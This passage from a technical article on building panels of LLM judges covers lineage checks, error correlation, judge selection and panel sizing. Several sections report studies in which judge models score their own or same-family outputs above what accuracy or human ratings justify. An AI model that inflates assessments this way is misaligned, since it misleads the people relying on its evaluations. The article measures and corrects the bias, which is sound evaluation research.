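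The method works on closed models, but it measures a model as deployed, including its system prompt and sampling settings. Instructions about writing style could therefore make a copy look unrelated to the original if they differ, or make two unrelated models look related if they are similar.

If models have published weights, we can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes a base model's weights only slightly, while networks that start training from different random values end up with different weights, so a close match is strong evidence of a common base. This comparison can't detect training on the same web data, or distillation from a teacher's text, since the student has its own weights. Someone can also hide a copy by reordering its neurons, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. Many of the strongest judges are closed models, so outsiders can't check their weights.

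None of these methods replaces measuring φ on labelled cases, because unrelated models can still make the same mistakes. A lineage check is most useful when labels are scarce or when a small sample gives a suspiciously low φ.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Shared mistakes can distort the scores a judge gives. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key for grading all the other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. The table shows why, for a judge that is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and two models that each give the judge's wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both the model and the judge get wrong.

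| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 900 |
| Right answers that the judge also gave | 560 | 780 |
| Wrong answers that the judge also gave | 96 | 48 |
| Answers the judge marks as right | 656 | 828 |

The judge gives credit for wrong answers that match its own and marks down correct answers to questions it got wrong. In some cases, models from the judge's own company gained much more than other models of similar accuracy.

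Goel and colleagues found a related bias when nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (an average correlation of 0.84), and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

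*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate favouritism from real differences in quality when outputs have no single correct answer. The ratings covered 5,364 outputs from nine models, which also served as the judges. The study modelled each judge's score as a function of the human score, the judge's general leniency, and separate bonuses for its own outputs and those of its family. GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their family higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Some judges gave their own outputs a bonus comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 0.02, so it could change which of the two ranked higher.

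Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open families compare answers from the same four families, and collected 9,312 judgments. The obvious test is whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than it supports the others'. By that test, Qwen looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.4). However, Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. The fairer test compares the support that the same family's answers received from different judges:

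| Answers from | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) All four families benefited from being judged by a model of the same family, and Yi gained as much as Qwen. The effect was no smaller on 248 comparisons where the researchers could also control for human annotators' verdicts. Judges could predict their own family's text more easily, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove predictability causes the bias. The models date from 2024, and none are closed.

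*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many earlier studies overstated how much judges favour their own outputs. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, and it will then often pick its own wrong answer. The study therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge still voted for the replacement. Only 51% of the earlier results it re-examined remained statistically significant. On one reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.5% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. On another test, however, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own answers by 22.9 points.

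Naming the author can create a bias by itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), self-preference disappeared when judges were not told whose work they were scoring. Labeling the work as the judge's own raised the score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Judge prompts should therefore leave out model names.

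Hiding model names from a judge won't remove a preference that comes from training. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies student models trained on data that another model generated. Judges favoured the student when the judge and the generator were the same model, when one had inherited from the other, or when both belonged to the same family. A GPT judge may therefore give an inflated score to a startup's chatbot trained on GPT outputs, even though the chatbot carries another company's name. This makes it important to check the lineage of the models under test as well as that of the judges.

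### How mixing families can balance the bias

Suppose two chatbots from different families, A and B, are equally good, and each judge adds 7 percentage points to the win rate of the chatbot from its own family. With two judges from A's family, A wins 57% of comparisons. If we replace one of them with a judge from B's family, A wins 57% of comparisons under one judge and 43% under the other, which averages to the correct 50%.

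Suppose this swap lowers φ from 0.44 to 0.39, about the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs in the nine-judge panel. The effective votes of the two judges then rise only from 1.39 to 1.44. That small increase does not reflect the 7-point bias that the swap removed. Adding more cases or more judges from A's family would not have reduced that bias.

The balance is exact only if both families favour their relatives equally. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with one equally weighted judge from each of the four families would add about 2.1 points to Gemma's support and 0.8 to Llama's, giving Gemma an unearned advantage of about 1.3 points over Llama. A chatbot from a fifth family would get no bonus. Judges unrelated to any of the chatbots avoid the problem, if they are accurate enough.

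### A different kind of judge

If families are so alike, a judge of a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by comparing two decision models, the Decider and TypeSafe's Jev, with three language-model judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

For each decision model, Jev and the Decider, the researchers took the 12 most confident errors from each of seven rating tasks and looked up the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts for each decision model, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer and 218 (86.5%) repeated the Decider's. To estimate the repetition expected if errors were independent, the researchers counted how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and gold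 label. The expected rate was 50.3% for Jev's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

Doubtful labels may account for some of these repeated errors. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on cases that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those 72.

The overlap limits how much a decision model can improve accuracy. The researchers simulated a cascade, in which a decision model grades every case and passes its least confident verdicts to a language model. With the three cheaper language models, the cascade was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same cases they scored. Price is the stronger argument for decision models, since the three language models cost 16 to 357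 times as much to run.

The Decider did differ from the other judges on one set of learner essays. It matched the human rating on 47.1% of verdicts, compared with 14.1% to 29.8% for the language models, and the language models repeated its confident errors no more often than expected. The researchers could not explain this result.

Judges with different output formats may still share a lineage. The Decider is derived from Qwen, and TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data, so neither model is a clean test of a judge with separate origins. Using different evidence may help more than using a different design. Shu replaced one judge with test results from running the program, whereas the other judges had only read its code.

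## Choosing which judges to include

A team that has tested a dozen candidate judges and can run only five will usually pick the five most accurate. No other five can do better if the judges err independently. When their errors overlap, a slightly weaker judge that fails on different cases can improve the panel more than another strong one. The gain from choosing judges this way is small. The best measured improvement over the most accurate judges is about one percentage point, on cases not used to choose the panel.

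### When the most accurate judges are the best choice

Turkmen and colleagues prove that the k most accurate judges form the best panel of size k when the judges are independent, the task has two labels, and each judge is right more than half the time. The proof shows that adding noise to a judge can make it equivalent to a less accurate one. For example, if a judge is wrong 20% of the time, flipping one in three of its verdicts at random makes it wrong on 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 40% of cases, exactly like an independent judge with a 40% error rate. Adding noise can't turn a worse judge into a better one, so replacing a judge with a less accurate one can only lose information.

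The proof compares panels of the same size, so it does not show that a larger panel is better. If a judge that is right 95% of the time joins two independent judges that are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 81.6% of the time.

### What a new judge adds

When judges' errors are correlated, a candidate's value depends on which judges are already on the panel. Turkmen and colleagues measure this value with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, in bits. If the two labels are equally common, identifying the correct label for a case takes one bit of information. A verdict from a judge that is right 80% of the time provides 0.278 bits.

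The information that a new judge adds to a panel then has three parts:

gain = relevance − redundancy + error dependence

Relevance is how much the candidate's verdict by itself reveals about the correct label. Redundancy is how much the other judges' verdicts reveal about the candidate's verdict. Error dependence is how much the other judges' mistakes reveal about the candidate's mistakes. The formula needs a fourth term if the judges' errors depend on which label is correct. The table applies the formula to adding a second judge to a first when each is right 80% of the time.

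| φ between the two judges | Relevance | Redundancy | Error dependence | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.278 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.322 |
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.366 | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0 |

A second judge can't reduce the information we have, because we can always ignore its verdict. Yet at φ = 0.5, redundancy is larger than relevance, so relevance minus redundancy is negative. The error-dependence term corrects for this. mRMR, a common rule for choosing inputs to statistical models, uses only relevance and redundancy, so it penalises accurate judges too heavily for agreeing with one another.

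The plus sign in front of error dependence makes sense for an optimal decoder, even though correlated errors are the main weakness of panels. An optimal decoder uses how often each pattern of verdicts occurs with each label to pick the likelier label. When one judge shares another's mistakes, its verdicts can indicate when to trust the other judge.

Suppose judges A and B are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Judge C is right only half the time, but it is wrong on every case that A gets wrong, and its errors have nothing to do with B's. Here are 1,000 cases:

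| Verdicts | A is right | A is wrong | Majority picks | Optimal decoder picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 400 | 40 | The shared verdict | The shared verdict |
| A and B agree, C differs | 240 | 0 | A and B's verdict | A and B's verdict |
| A and C agree, B differs | 100 | 160 | A's verdict | B's verdict |
| B and C agree, A differs | 60 | 0 | B's verdict | A's verdict |

C is never right when A is wrong, so whenever they disagree, A must be right. The decoder uses this to settle disagreements between A and B. Adding C raises the decoder's accuracy by six points, from 800 correct cases to 860, but lowers the majority vote's accuracy by six points, to 740 correct cases. If C's errors were unrelated to A's, C's votes would give the decoder no useful information. Whether to include a judge therefore depends partly on how the panel will combine votes.

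### Building a panel one judge at a time

Finding the best panel would mean checking every combination, so Turkmen and colleagues use a greedy method that adds one judge at a time:

1. Pick the judge whose verdicts reveal most about the correct label.
2. For each remaining candidate, estimate how much information it would add to the judges already chosen.
3. Add the candidate with the largest gain.
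4. Repeat the last two steps until the panel reaches the size the budget allows.

They estimated these quantities by counting verdict patterns on 80% of the cases. They used the same counts to approximate the optimal decoder with a lookup table that returns the more common label for each pattern. They measured the error rate on the other 20%. Each figure below is the average of 30 evaluations, with five random splits of the results from each of six runs.

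The tasks were the true-or-false medical statements (MEDMCQA) and film reviews (IMDB) described earlier, plus true-or-false statements made from general knowledge questions (MMLU).

| Error rate on test cases | MEDMCQA | MMLU | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate judge alone | 17.1% | 15.1% | 3.54% |
| Three most accurate | 17.4% | 15.2% | 3.39% |
| Greedy panel of three | 16.4% | 14.8% | 3.58% |
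| Five most accurate | 17.0% | 14.9% | 3.77% |
| Greedy panel of five | 16.3% | 14.2% | 3.35% |
| All 12 or 13 judges | 18.8% | 17.1% | 4.13% |

On MEDMCQA and MMLU, the greedy panels did better at both sizes. On IMDB, where all the judges are accurate and their errors overlap heavily, the three most accurate judges beat the greedy three, and all the differences are small.

The lookup table accounts for part of the greedy method's lead. With a plain majority vote, the five most accurate judges had error rates of 17.0%, 14.7% and 3.57%, which leaves the greedy panels ahead by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points. The greedy panels used the lookup table in every comparison, so these results don't show that a majority vote among the same judges would do as well. The table also explains why the full pool did worst, since twelve judges can produce 4,096 patterns of verdicts, too many to learn from about 6,700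 cases.

On MEDMCQA, the five most accurate judges were four OpenAI models and Qwen3-235B, with an average accuracy of 80.2%. The greedy method selected the two best, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. This lowered the average accuracy to 78.4%, but the added variety more than made up for the loss. The mRMR rule selected GPT-5-chat and then the two least accurate models in the pool, and its five judges averaged 71.9%. Variety did not make up for this larger loss, and the five judges' majority vote was wrong 22.0% of the time, far more often than GPT-5-chat alone.

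### Three ways to size a panel of 32

Li and colleagues searched most thoroughly for better panels. They ran their 32 judges on 1,000 cases from each of the three language-inference sets in the nine-judge study. They also had a slightly different group of 32 judges mark 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. At least 50 people had rated each comment.

The full panel's majority vote was right on 68.6% of MNLI cases, 86.5% of SNLI cases and 93.0% of AlphaNLI cases. It beat the best single judge only on SNLI, by 1.2 points.

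Li and colleagues sized the panel in three ways:

| Effective size of 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary error (effective votes, from φ) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Distributional error | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Spectral diversity | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The binary-error size is the familiar n_eff, which uses only whether each judge matched the majority label.

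The distributional size is the number of randomly chosen people whose votes would match the overall human split as closely, on average, as the panel's votes do. Suppose people divide 60–30–10 over three labels, and every judge picks the most popular one. The squared distance between the panel's split and the human split is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The expected squared distance is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54 for one randomly chosen person and 0.54/m for m people. The unanimous panel is therefore worth 0.54/0.26, or about 2.1 people, however many judges it has. Li and colleagues average both distances over all cases before dividing. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 people on the language-inference sets.

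Spectral diversity, mentioned earlier, measures how varied the differences between the judges' votes and the human split are. Compute how similar these differences are for each pair of judges, on a scale from −1 to 1, and apply

diversity = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean squared similarity)

A final step converts the result into a number of randomly drawn human labels, which changes it by only about 1%.

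This is the formula for n_eff with the similarities squared, which makes a large difference. If every pair among 32 judges had a similarity of 0.4, the formula would give 2.4 without squaring and 5.4 with it. When Li and colleagues applied the squared formula to the ordinary φ values, they got 3.54 for the panel on MNLI, instead of 1.97 effective votes. Replacing φ with the comparison to human opinion raised the figure only a little further, to 4.23. A panel with a spectral size of 6.5 therefore does not vote like 6.5 independent judges.

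The spectral sizes also depend on the number of human labels per case. With only five, they fell to between 3.35 and 4.36 on the language-inference sets, because chance variation in how the human labels split shifts every judge's difference from that split in the same direction.

### When more diversity means a worse match with people

Squaring discards the sign of a similarity. For example, suppose people are split 50–50 on every case, and a panel has two unrelated pairs of judges. The panel has a diversity of 2 whether the judges in each pair always agree or always contradict each other. But a panel of contradicting pairs always splits two against two, which matches the people exactly, while a panel of agreeing pairs is unanimous on half of the cases.

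The diversity score can even rise as the panel's match to the human split gets worse. If the two matching pairs are replaced with four judges that all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, diversity rises from 2 to 2.29, because squaring shrinks 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves 1 unchanged. But the average unsquared similarity also rises, from 1/3 to 1/2, so less of the judges' error cancels out and the panel's squared distance from the human split grows from 0.25 to 0.31.

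Spectral diversity also ignores how far each judge's opinions are from people's. A judge with unusual opinions adds diversity but also moves the panel away from the split in human opinion. This seems to matter most on AlphaNLI. For panels of equal size, the rank correlation between diversity and closeness to human opinion was at least 0.96 on MNLI but only 0.22 to 0.42 on AlphaNLI. After Li and colleagues allowed for each judge's distance from human opinion, the AlphaNLI correlation rose to at least 0.94.

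### Searching every small panel

Li and colleagues then scored all 201,376 possible five-judge panels and all 3,365,856 seven-judge panels on each of the four sets. In all eight cases, at least one other panel beat the panel of the most accurate judges on both majority accuracy and spectral diversity. Panels that beat it on accuracy were nearly always also more diverse.

Finding such a panel doesn't require a full search. The researchers started with a panel of the most accurate judges and tried every way of swapping one or two of them. The table shows the most diverse panel that was more accurate than the starting panel, and the most accurate panel they found.

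| Test set and panel size | Accuracy of the most accurate judges | Swaps for diversity: accuracy | Swaps for diversity: spectral diversity | Swaps for accuracy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 5 | 73.3% | +0.80 points | +27.6% | +1.00 points |
| MNLI, 7 | 72.2% | +0.20 | +24.8% | +2.35 |
| SNLI, 5 | 86.9% | +0.25 | +56.0% | +1.50 |
| SNLI, 7 | 85.9% | +1.10 | +52.3% | +2.70 |
| AlphaNLI, 5 | 93.8% | +0.20 | +43.9% | +0.80 |
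| AlphaNLI, 7 | 93.9% | +0.10 | +43.0% | +0.70 |
| Toxicity, 5 | 68.5% | +0.30 | +51.6% | +1.40 |
| Toxicity, 7 | 68.6% | +0.10 | +41.9% | +0.80 |

Some of the swaps look counterintuitive because they replace accurate judges with much less accurate ones. The five most accurate judges on SNLI were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5, two Qwen models and GLM-5.1. The search for diversity replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, and one of the Qwen models with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 30th of 32, and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last. The panels chosen for diversity also matched human opinion better, with distributional sizes 11% to 33% larger than those of the starting panels.

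The researchers measured these gains on the same cases they used to choose the panels, as they acknowledge. Each search compared 3,645 panels of five or 6,475 panels of seven, so the best panel will look good partly by luck. On 1,000 cases, a gain of 0.1 points is a single case. If a swap changes whether the majority is right on 60 cases, chance alone will typically move the number of correct majority verdicts by about eight in either direction, which is more than most of the accuracy gains from the swaps for diversity.

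A repeat test used the full language-inference sets, with about 1,500 to 1,600 cases each, and replaced six of the judges. Some swaps again improved both diversity and accuracy. Diversity rose by 24% to 48%, but accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points, or between half a case and about four cases. (Half a case is possible because tied votes earn partial credit.) The panels were again chosen and scored on the same cases, most of which came from the original samples.

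The gain in diversity is probably more reliable than the gain in accuracy. Diverse panels found by searching half of the cases were then measured on the other half, where they still had clearly higher spectral diversity than all 32 judges together on MNLI and SNLI, but hardly any higher on AlphaNLI. The second half was also used to choose the panel size, so this was not a fully independent test. The safest conclusion is that a team can often replace one of several similar strong judges with a weaker, less similar one with no visible loss. Nobody has shown that these particular swaps make a majority vote more accurate on new cases.

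Choosing judges from different families does little to make a panel more diverse. Among nine-judge panels, allowing at most one judge per family raised the median spectral size by about 0.1 on two of the three language-inference sets and did not raise it on the third.

### Why diversity scores predict accuracy poorly

Machine-learning researchers had the same hopes for diversity long before language models. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of it, including the correlation φ, and concluded that their results "raise some doubts about the usefulness of diversity measures" for building real ensembles.

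A diversity measure based on how evenly the votes divide can give the same score to a group whose majority is always right and a group whose majority is always wrong. In one example, the first group has two classifiers that are always right and one that is always wrong, and the second has two that are always wrong and one that is always right. The measure gives both groups the highest possible diversity.

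In 2002, Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten measures on groups of three classifiers. Only two tracked the accuracy of the majority vote reasonably well: the double fault, which is the share of cases that both members of a pair get wrong, and a measure of how unevenly errors pile up on hard cases. This did not surprise them, because both measures contain information about accuracy.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, repeated the exercise with language models that answered questions rather than judging answers. Kim formed every possible group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, 22 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and 20 on MuSiQue (questions that require combining several documents). In every group, at least one of the other two models was right on some question that the best one missed. But the majority vote beat the best member in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61%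 of groups respectively, and on average it was 3.7, 2.7 and 7.1 percentage points less accurate. Many of these groups combined a strong model with two much weaker ones, which a sensible team would not do, so the figures are weak evidence of how well-chosen panels would perform.

The study is more useful as evidence about the diversity measures. One measure is the share of cases in which at least one of two models is wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time score 19%, and two that are each right 60% of the time score 64%. The weaker pair looks far more diverse only because it makes more mistakes. Across Kim's groups, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate.

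The double fault did better. Among groups with similar best and average accuracy, those with fewer shared errors tended to gain more from voting, with rank correlations of −0.40, −0.52 and −0.18 on the three tests. The correlations weakened to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07 when Kim controlled for each member's accuracy. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because the double fault is the P₂ in the earlier formula for the error rate of a three-way majority.

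φ corrects for error rates, but it can still mislead anyone who relies on it alone. A judge that tosses a coin has a φ of about 0 with every other judge. If it replaces one of three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time, the formula still gives three effective votes, but the majority's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 80%. A low φ is therefore only useful among judges that are already accurate enough.

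### Choosing different judges for each case

All of these methods choose one panel for every case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, choose a new one each time, with a system from the bank Wells Fargo called Jury-on-Demand. It tries to predict which judges will be reliable on the text in front of them:

1. For each judge and each criterion, train a small statistical model on cases with human scores. It predicts whether the judge's score will fall close to the human score, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic.
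2. For a new case, compute every judge's predicted reliability and pick the K judges with the highest values.
3. Average their scores, giving each judge a weight proportional to its predicted reliability.

If the three chosen judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and give scores of 3, 3 and 1, the weighted average is 2.42, compared with a plain average of 2.33. When the chosen judges have similar reliabilities, weighting changes the average little, and the choice of judges matters more.

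The researchers used ten judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to score summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. They trained the system on 60% of the cases, tuned K and the other settings on 20%, tested on the remaining 20%, and repeated this over ten random splits. The system had the highest average correlation with human scores on all six combinations of task and criterion. On whether an answer stuck to its documents, its rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.68, against 0.63 for the best single judge, 0.58 for the average of all ten, and 0.65 for a fixed weighting learned from the training cases. The comparison with fixed weights is the fairest because both methods used human scores. By that comparison, choosing judges case by case raised the correlation by about 0.03.

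Gemini 2.0 Flash shows where the benefit comes from. It did about as well as stronger judges on short answers, but it often gave full marks to unsupported content in long ones. The system learned to pick it less often for long answers.

Jury-on-Demand predicts each judge's reliability separately and doesn't account for correlated errors, so it can pick three judges that are likely to fail together. It also needs many human scores. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, and when the researchers held out whole subject areas, only some of what the system had learned carried over to them. For a team with a few hundred labels or a changing task, a fixed panel is the safer choice.

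### A practical rule

The evidence supports choosing judges that are accurate and have low error correlation, then checking the chosen panel on new cases. No study has tested this exact combination.

1. Set a minimum accuracy, and check it separately for each label. A floor about ten points below the best judge is a reasonable start. The greedy method's weakest pick on MEDMCQA was about ten points below the best model there, and in the 32-judge study the least accurate judge was 9 to 14 points below the best on the language-inference sets. (Weaker judges can still be useful if the panel's combining rule learns how far to trust each one.)
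2. Start with the most accurate judge. From the candidates above the floor, add the one with the lowest average φ with the current members. If two are nearly tied, take the more accurate one.
3. Once the panel has an odd number of members, compute its majority accuracy on the selection part of the labelled set. Compare it with the best single judge and with the same number of most accurate judges, and try swapping one member at a time.
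4. Run the chosen panel and both alternatives once on the test part.

Suppose there are five candidates:

| Judge | Accuracy | φ with A | φ with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | – | 0.30 |
| B | 83% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C | 80% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| D | 78% | 0.30 | – |
| E | 55% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A floor of 74% excludes judge E, even though it has the lowest correlations. The panel starts with A and adds D. C takes the third place because its average φ with A and D is 0.40, compared with 0.475 for B. The final panel is A, C and D, whereas the simple rule would have chosen A, B and C. With 200 labelled cases, the difference between 0.40 and 0.475 could easily be chance, so choosing B for its higher accuracy would be just as reasonable.

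The final check compares the chosen panel with a panel of the most accurate judges, counting only the test cases where one panel is right and the other wrong. If, out of 1,000 test cases, only the chosen panel is right on 40 and only the other panel is right on 25, the chosen panel leads by 15 cases, or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for that lead is about −1 to 31 cases, so it could still be due to chance. The chosen panel should also be compared with the best single judge, which is cheaper and, as Rao and Callison-Burch found, often hard to beat. If the chosen panel has no clear lead on the test cases, accuracy is not a reason to pay for it.

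## When to stop adding judges

Every judge costs money on every case, and the benefit of adding another usually shrinks as the panel grows. Falling correlation between judges doesn't cause this decline. If a team draws judges at random from a pool, the expected average φ between pairs is the same for three judges as for 30. If it adds the least correlated judges first, the average φ tends to rise.

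### What one more judge adds

Suppose every pair of judges has the same φ. Going from k judges to k + 1 takes n_eff from k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) to (k + 1)/(1 + kφ). Over a common denominator, the numerator of the difference is (k + 1)(1 + (k − 1)φ) − k(1 + kφ), which simplifies to 1 − φ:

Gain from judge k + 1 = (1 − φ) / [(1 + (k − 1)φ)(1 + kφ)]

Each judge adds a full vote if φ is 0. If φ is positive, both brackets in the denominator grow with k, so doubling the number of judges in a large panel cuts the gain from adding another to about a quarter of what it was.

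| Judge added | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4th | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 5th | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10th | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 11th | 0.10 (0.095) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A team that requires each judge to add at least 0.1 effective votes would stop at 10 judges if φ is 0.2, at five if it is 0.39 and at three if it is 0.6. Under this rule, lower correlation justifies a larger panel because each further judge adds more new information. If the team instead wants a fixed number of effective votes, lower correlation means it needs fewer judges. It would need three judges to reach two effective votes at φ = 0.2 and six at φ = 0.39, and it could not reach two with any number of judges at φ = 0.6.

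The threshold of 0.1 is arbitrary, and counting correct verdicts better shows whether a judge is worth its price. Under the beta-binomial model, if each judge is right 70% of the time and φ = 0.4, the majority's accuracy is 72.16% with three judges and 72.94% with five. On 100,000 cases, adding the two judges would take 200,000 more calls and produce about 780 more correct verdicts, or one for every 256 calls.

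That comparison leaves out a panel of four because a fourth judge of the same quality would not make a majority vote between two labels more accurate. If a coin toss settles ties, a panel of four is exactly as accurate as three of its members chosen at random. Dropping one judge can't overturn a lead of two or more votes, and in a tie it leaves either side ahead with equal probability. The fourth judge still raises n_eff, which matters if the panel averages scores. Adding judges two at a time makes more sense for majority votes.

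Kohli's average panel gained little after five judges. On the same language-inference tasks, Li and colleagues project that doubling the 32-judge panel to 64 would raise its distributional size by only 0.04 to 0.12 people. Panels that average scores can level off later. Li and colleagues tested Jury-on-Demand, the system that picks judges for each case, and got the best results for the completeness of summaries with seven or eight judges. For whether an answer stuck to its documents, results peaked at five judges and again at eight.

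### Testing a particular candidate

Real candidates differ, so a team needs to know whether a particular judge would help a particular panel. Let r be the candidate's average φ with the k current members. The entries in the panel's table of correlations, including the 1s on the diagonal, add up to k²/n_eff. The candidate brings a 1 for itself and 2k entries that average r, so

new n_eff = (k + 1)² / (k²/n_eff + 1 + 2kr)

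This is higher than the old n_eff only if

r < [(2k + 1)/n_eff − 1] / 2k

The limit on the right equals the panel's average φ plus an allowance of (1 − average φ)(k + 1)/2k². A candidate can therefore raise n_eff even if it is somewhat more correlated with the members than they are with one another. The allowance shrinks quickly as judges are added. If the panel's average φ is 0.35, the allowance is 0.24 for two judges, 0.08 for five and 0.04 for ten.

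Suppose a team has six candidates. In order of accuracy they are A1, B, A2, C, D and E, and A1 and A2 come from the same family. These are their error correlations:

| | B | A2 | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A2 | – | – | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| D | – | – | – | – | 0.40 |

Following the previous section's rule, the team starts with A1 and repeatedly adds the least correlated candidate, which also gives the highest n_eff.

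| Judge added | Average φ with the members | Limit | Average φ of the new panel | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.325 | 0.531 | 0.300 | 1.88 |
| D | 0.350 | 0.456 | 0.325 | 2.03 |
| B | 0.388 | 0.430 | 0.350 | 2.08 |
| A2 | 0.430 | 0.428 | 0.377 | 2.08 |

The panel's average φ rises at every step, but n_eff also rises until the last step, when A2 is added. A2 narrowly exceeds the limit and lowers n_eff from 2.083 to 2.081. With a threshold of 0.1, the team would stop after D, because B adds only 0.06. The three most accurate candidates, A1, B and A2, have an n_eff of 1.43, which is lower than that of A1 and E alone.

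No labelled set of realistic size could show whether A2 belongs on this panel. Even with 1,000 cases, the 95% interval for n_eff in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* ran from 2.07 to 2.31. A team can estimate the gain from one judge more precisely than n_eff, because it computes n_eff with and without that judge on the same cases. It can get an interval for the gain by bootstrapping the cases and recomputing the gain for each resample.

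### Why accuracy needs its own check

E is the least accurate candidate, but it joins the panel first because n_eff doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose A1 is right 86% of the time, C 80% and E only 60%, on a task with two labels. With the correlations above, A1 and C are both wrong on 8.4% of cases, A1 and E on 9.8%, and C and E on 12.9%. By the earlier formula for three judges, the majority's error rate is the sum of these, 31.1%, minus twice the share of cases on which all three are wrong. That share can't exceed 8.4%, so the majority is wrong on at least 14.4% of cases. A1 alone is wrong on 14%, so the panel is less accurate than its best member, despite having 1.88 effective votes.

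The previous section's accuracy floor would have excluded this E, and its final check against the best single judge guards against less obvious cases. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports a clear failure of this kind in a production system. The researchers paired GPT-5.4-mini with a weaker judge that added almost nothing but noise: GPT-5.4-mini was right in 142 of the 154 cases where the two disagreed. The paper recommends checking that a candidate clearly beats chance on labelled cases from the task, and that neither judge is right in nearly all the disagreements.

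### Measuring the gain in prediction error

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, account for accuracy and correlation together by measuring how much a candidate improves the panel's predictions:

1. Run every candidate on a labelled set and split the cases into fitting, validation and test parts.
2. On the fitting part, group the cases by the current panel's pattern of verdicts and compute how often the gold label is positive in each group. That share becomes the panel's predicted probability for any case with the same pattern. A new pattern gets the overall share.
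3. On the validation part, compute the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the gold label, which is 0 or 1. Repeat this with each candidate added. The drop in this prediction error is the candidate's conditional gain.
4. Subtract a charge for the candidate's cost. Add the candidate with the best result if it clears a threshold τ, and otherwise stop:

gain − λ × cost > τ

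Here λ sets how much prediction error the team wants removed for each unit of cost.

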